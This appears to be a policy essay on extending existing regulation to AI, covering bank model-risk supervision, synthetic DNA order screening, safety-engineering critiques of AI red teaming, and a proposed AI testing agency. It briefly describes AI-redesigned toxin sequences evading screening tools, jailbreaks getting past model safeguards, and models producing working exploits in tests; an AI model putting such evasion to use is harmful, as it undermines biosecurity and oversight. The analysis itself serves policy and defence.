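Banks use statistical models to estimate things like how many borrowers will default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. Under the guidance, banks keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers check them. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the guidance in 2017.

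The guidance could cover machine learning models that predict defaults, because a bank can compare their predictions with what borrowers later do. But a generative model that summarises a loan file or answers a customer's question doesn't produce a single estimate to check. Regulators anticipated this issue. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021), they asked banks how they were using AI and what controls would suit it.

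The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance and left out generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, explaining in a footnote that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The revision also relaxed the rest of the process. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though examiners can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

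The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that supervisors' general expectations for risk management still apply to generative tools. But banks lost the chance to use a shared, detailed method for these tools. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued with the guidance, said only that the agencies would soon ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

Bank examiners began asking about AI without waiting for a new rule. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that regulators were raising it in routine examinations by June. In September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions and risk tiers for its members' examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), so trained examiners were already in place to ask those questions.

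The OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI on 4 November. It told them to treat AI as something that can add to a bank's existing risks, not as a separate category of risk. A system's risk rating can depend on what would happen if it failed, how much it does on its own and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments could therefore be rated riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

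This is a sensible way to extend the process, because an examiner can see what a bank lets a model do without knowing everything the model can do. But according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, so it creates no new duties.

Bank examiners also have limited reach over the companies that build the models. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor might not give a bank its code, data or methods, but still considers validating the vendor's product an important part of managing risk. Some regulators can't examine vendors at all. GAO, Congress's audit office, has asked Congress since 2015 to consider letting the credit union regulator examine technology providers.

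Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. State attorneys general want Congress to go further than the federal agencies, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. If she is right, examiners with adequate tools could still struggle to act on the problems they find.

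### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order DNA from companies that make it chemically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the safeguards on these orders back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. By the mid-2000s, private organisations had developed software that companies could voluntarily use to screen orders by comparing them with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

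AI can weaken that comparison. A protein design model can generate a toxin variant that may still work despite its different sequence. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that such sequences could get past screening tools, and the tools' makers patched them. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) then tested four patched tools on fragments of redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still sees an urgent need for new screening methods because design tools will keep improving.

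The US government made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding in 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describe the main differences between the two.

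| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of sequence | Suppliers screen each stretch of 200 nucleotides, with a change to 50 due in October 2026 | Suppliers screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Screening software | Suppliers choose their own | NIST must verify it |
| Machines that print DNA in a laboratory | Rules cover their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use |
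| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to check purchases.

The main advantage of screening orders, for AI policy, is that nobody has to classify a model. A supplier checks an order the same way whether the customer got the design from Mythos 5, an open-weight model or a textbook. Screening therefore still works after someone copies a model's weights or removes its safeguards.

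But the policy has large gaps. It exempts privately funded laboratories and individuals, so suppliers that serve only those customers have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt worries someone could still combine short pieces of DNA from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that there are other ways to make a dangerous pathogen and that the rules for laboratory machines apply only to new ones.

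A bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would extend gene synthesis screening to every supplier selling to US customers and require audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Major US synthesis companies support a law for the whole market, partly because careful firms now compete with firms that skip the checks. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, security experts and former White House officials make a similar appeal.

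Supporters also need a way to tell whether screening works. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also aims to keep legitimate orders cheap and easy. Few proposals for reviewing AI models have targets this specific for both safety and cost.

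### Old authority and new expertise

An established regulator can usually act sooner than a new one because it already has legal powers, staff who know the industry, and procedures for challenging its decisions. Companies also know roughly what it expects of them. With the DNA policy, for example, the government could attach screening to grant conditions without waiting for Congress.

But none of these advantages is guaranteed. Bank regulators had 15 years of experience with model risk and still left out the newest models. Export officials had the power to stop access to Fable 5, but they had no settled test for whether its safeguards were good enough.

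A new body can hire people specifically to test what AI models can do. A medical device reviewer or bank examiner would not normally know how to get a working browser attack out of a model, as OpenAI's security experts did with GPT-6 Astra. A specialist body could also examine a model before anyone has built a product on it. Access to secret threat information is a weaker argument for a new body, since agencies such as the NSA already have it.

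Rasser proposes a statutory agency built on CAISI. It would review powerful models for 30 days before release and publish unclassified findings. If a serious threat appeared after release, the agency could carry out a 72-hour emergency review and order temporary measures, which it would have to justify in writing within 30 days.

Seventy-two hours would be too short to test a frontier model from scratch, but Rasser says reviewers would be checking one specific claim against results they already had from the pre-release review. That is plausible for a case like Amazon's finding about Fable 5, where the reviewers would have had a prompt to try. It would be much harder to find out in three days how many similar prompts would work.

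Critics expect AI companies to capture such an agency. Rasser replies that informal decisions are at least as vulnerable, since the June shutdown began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary. As safeguards, he suggests staggered terms for the agency's leaders, several competing evaluators and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. Extending an old process doesn't remove the danger of capture. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists it among the risks for DNA screening.

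### Has AI safety weakened safety engineering?

AI developers have borrowed much of their vocabulary from engineers who work on aircraft, power stations and weapons. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that developers use these terms without keeping the standards behind them. They call this "safety revisionism" and are most concerned about its use to justify putting general-purpose models into military systems.

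In established safety engineering, somebody first decides how much risk the public will accept. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, suggested limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Engineers then have to show that a particular system meets the limit. On one common scale, a protective system at the highest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

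A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set a target, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target set beforehand. They make a similar complaint about red teaming, which in computer security tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. AI developers often use the term for trying to get harmful answers from a model.

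Their deeper objection is that, without a publicly agreed limit, a developer chooses both the acceptable risk and the tests for meeting it. OpenAI did this with its biology thresholds for GPT-6 Astra.

Defenders of capability testing can reply that older methods need information a model developer doesn't have. An aircraft is designed for a known use, while a general-purpose model may have no particular use when its developer must decide whether to release it. Failure rates are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks. A jailbreak that nobody knows about may cause no harm for months, then cause thousands of failures in a day once someone posts it online.

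Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. In 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues, including researchers at AISI, published a template for arguing, in a safety case, that a model can't provide dangerous help with cyberattacks. The template breaks that claim into smaller ones and links each to test results. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability tests, so the disagreement is partly about what developers can justifiably claim from a good test result.

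Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism of capability testing is strongest when a model has a definite job. An army that wants to use a model to help select targets can specify the task and the acceptable error rate, and a general hacking or biology test can't replace that work. Their criticism is weaker when applied to tests for misuse. They called many of the feared capabilities speculative in 2025, but Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have since produced working exploits in tests. Developers need evidence from both task-specific tests and misuse tests, and they should not present a capability test as proof that a system is safe for a particular use.

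### When extension works

The four cases suggest that an old process is worth extending when causing the harm requires a step that the process already covers. For example, a person who wants to build a virus from synthetic DNA has to get the DNA somewhere. There was no such step for encryption once people could download it from foreign websites.

Reviewers also need something measurable to start from, such as key length, false alarms or DNA sequences. A clever designer could sometimes get around the sequence checks, but bank regulators had no equally simple check for a chatbot.

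Most cases must also be routine enough for a lighter procedure, such as a change control plan or self-classification, so that reviewers don't have to start again with every update. The existing body must have authority over the people who create the risk. DNA suppliers can ignore the new policy if none of their customers needs federal money, and bank examiners can't order an AI developer to change a model.

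Applied to two current choices, these conditions give different answers.

| Condition | Reporting jailbreaks | Releasing a model with strong cyber abilities |
|---|---|---|
| An existing step to supervise | Yes, researchers already report software flaws to companies and coordinators | Partly, because companies review software releases but no older public process clearly covers hosted access |
| Something to measure | Partly, because success rates and costs are measurable but severity takes judgement | Partly, because results depend on tools, computing power and the testers' effort |
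| Routine cases | Yes, deadlines and standard forms can handle many reports | Rarely, because each new version can behave differently |
| Authority over the people involved | Weak, because coordinators can't force a developer to respond | Weak, because export law controls transfers rather than releases as such |

It therefore makes sense to extend an old process for jailbreak reporting, because CERT/CC and coordinated disclosure already provide the basics. The new parts could be fairly small, such as a shared severity scale and a group of specialists for reports about biology or chemistry. The main weakness is that the process has no authority to make developers respond. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply from SpaceXAI, and a better reporting form would not have changed that, so developers would also need a duty to respond.

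The decision to release a model needs a new process. A secure development lifecycle can ensure that nobody inside the company skips a required test, but outsiders can't use it to judge whether the company chose a reasonable threshold. An "is informed" letter can stop access quickly, but it is a crude way to judge a safeguard. A specialist testing body with a clear legal role would be better at judging both thresholds and safeguards. It should be able to start testing before release, since GPT-6 Astra had dangerous abilities while OpenAI was still developing it.

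A reasonable objection to a new agency is that it will take too long to set up. DNA screening took from the mid-2000s to 2026 to go from voluntary software to verified screening, even though that only extended existing practice. A new agency also needs legislation, staff and money. Until it exists, the government may need to use export law as an emergency power in the worst cases. That doesn't make export licensing a good permanent system for deciding which models the public can use.

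### New testers for old regulators

A government can also divide the work by having a new group test what a model can do and an established regulator decide how to respond. The 2026 DNA policy already divides work this way. NIST will test the screening software, and the agencies that fund research can withhold money from institutions that break the rules.

The Fable 5 dispute shows what can go wrong when the link is informal. BIS credited CAISI with the analysis behind the June letter, but the government published no finding that anyone could check. Rasser wants Congress to deal separately with who evaluates a model and who can act on the result. He proposes remedies that become stricter as the evidence gets worse:

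- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would patch it and monitor for misuse.
- If a model gave moderate help with misuse, the developer would limit access and keep better logs.
- If people could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the government could impose temporary restrictions.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

The Amazon finding would warrant a patch if Anthropic's account of it is right, and restrictions or an emergency order if David Sacks's is. The list would not have settled which account was right, but the tester's finding would have determined the response, which could have been less drastic than a worldwide shutdown.

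One set of tests could serve several regulators. Rasser cites FedRAMP, a US programme that lets federal agencies reuse a security assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing their own. Bank examiners could similarly use CAISI's results on how easily outsiders can manipulate an AI agent, and the FDA could use results on how a model responds to suicidal users. Each regulator would still have to check the finished product, including any tools and instructions the bank or app maker had added.

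AI developers can also help improve existing processes. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's experimental watermark for AI-designed proteins, which is meant to give DNA suppliers more confidence about the sequences customers order. But a watermark helps only if the designer used a tool that adds one, so suppliers would still have to screen sequences without one.

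A test result can't expand a regulator's powers. The FDA would still need evidence of a medical purpose before it could act on a general chatbot, however badly the chatbot did in CAISI's tests.

Money is a more immediate problem, because the DNA policy and the proposals for AI testing both rely on NIST and its staff. The policy makes NIST's new duties depend on available funding. Rasser reports that CAISI, which is part of NIST, has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year.
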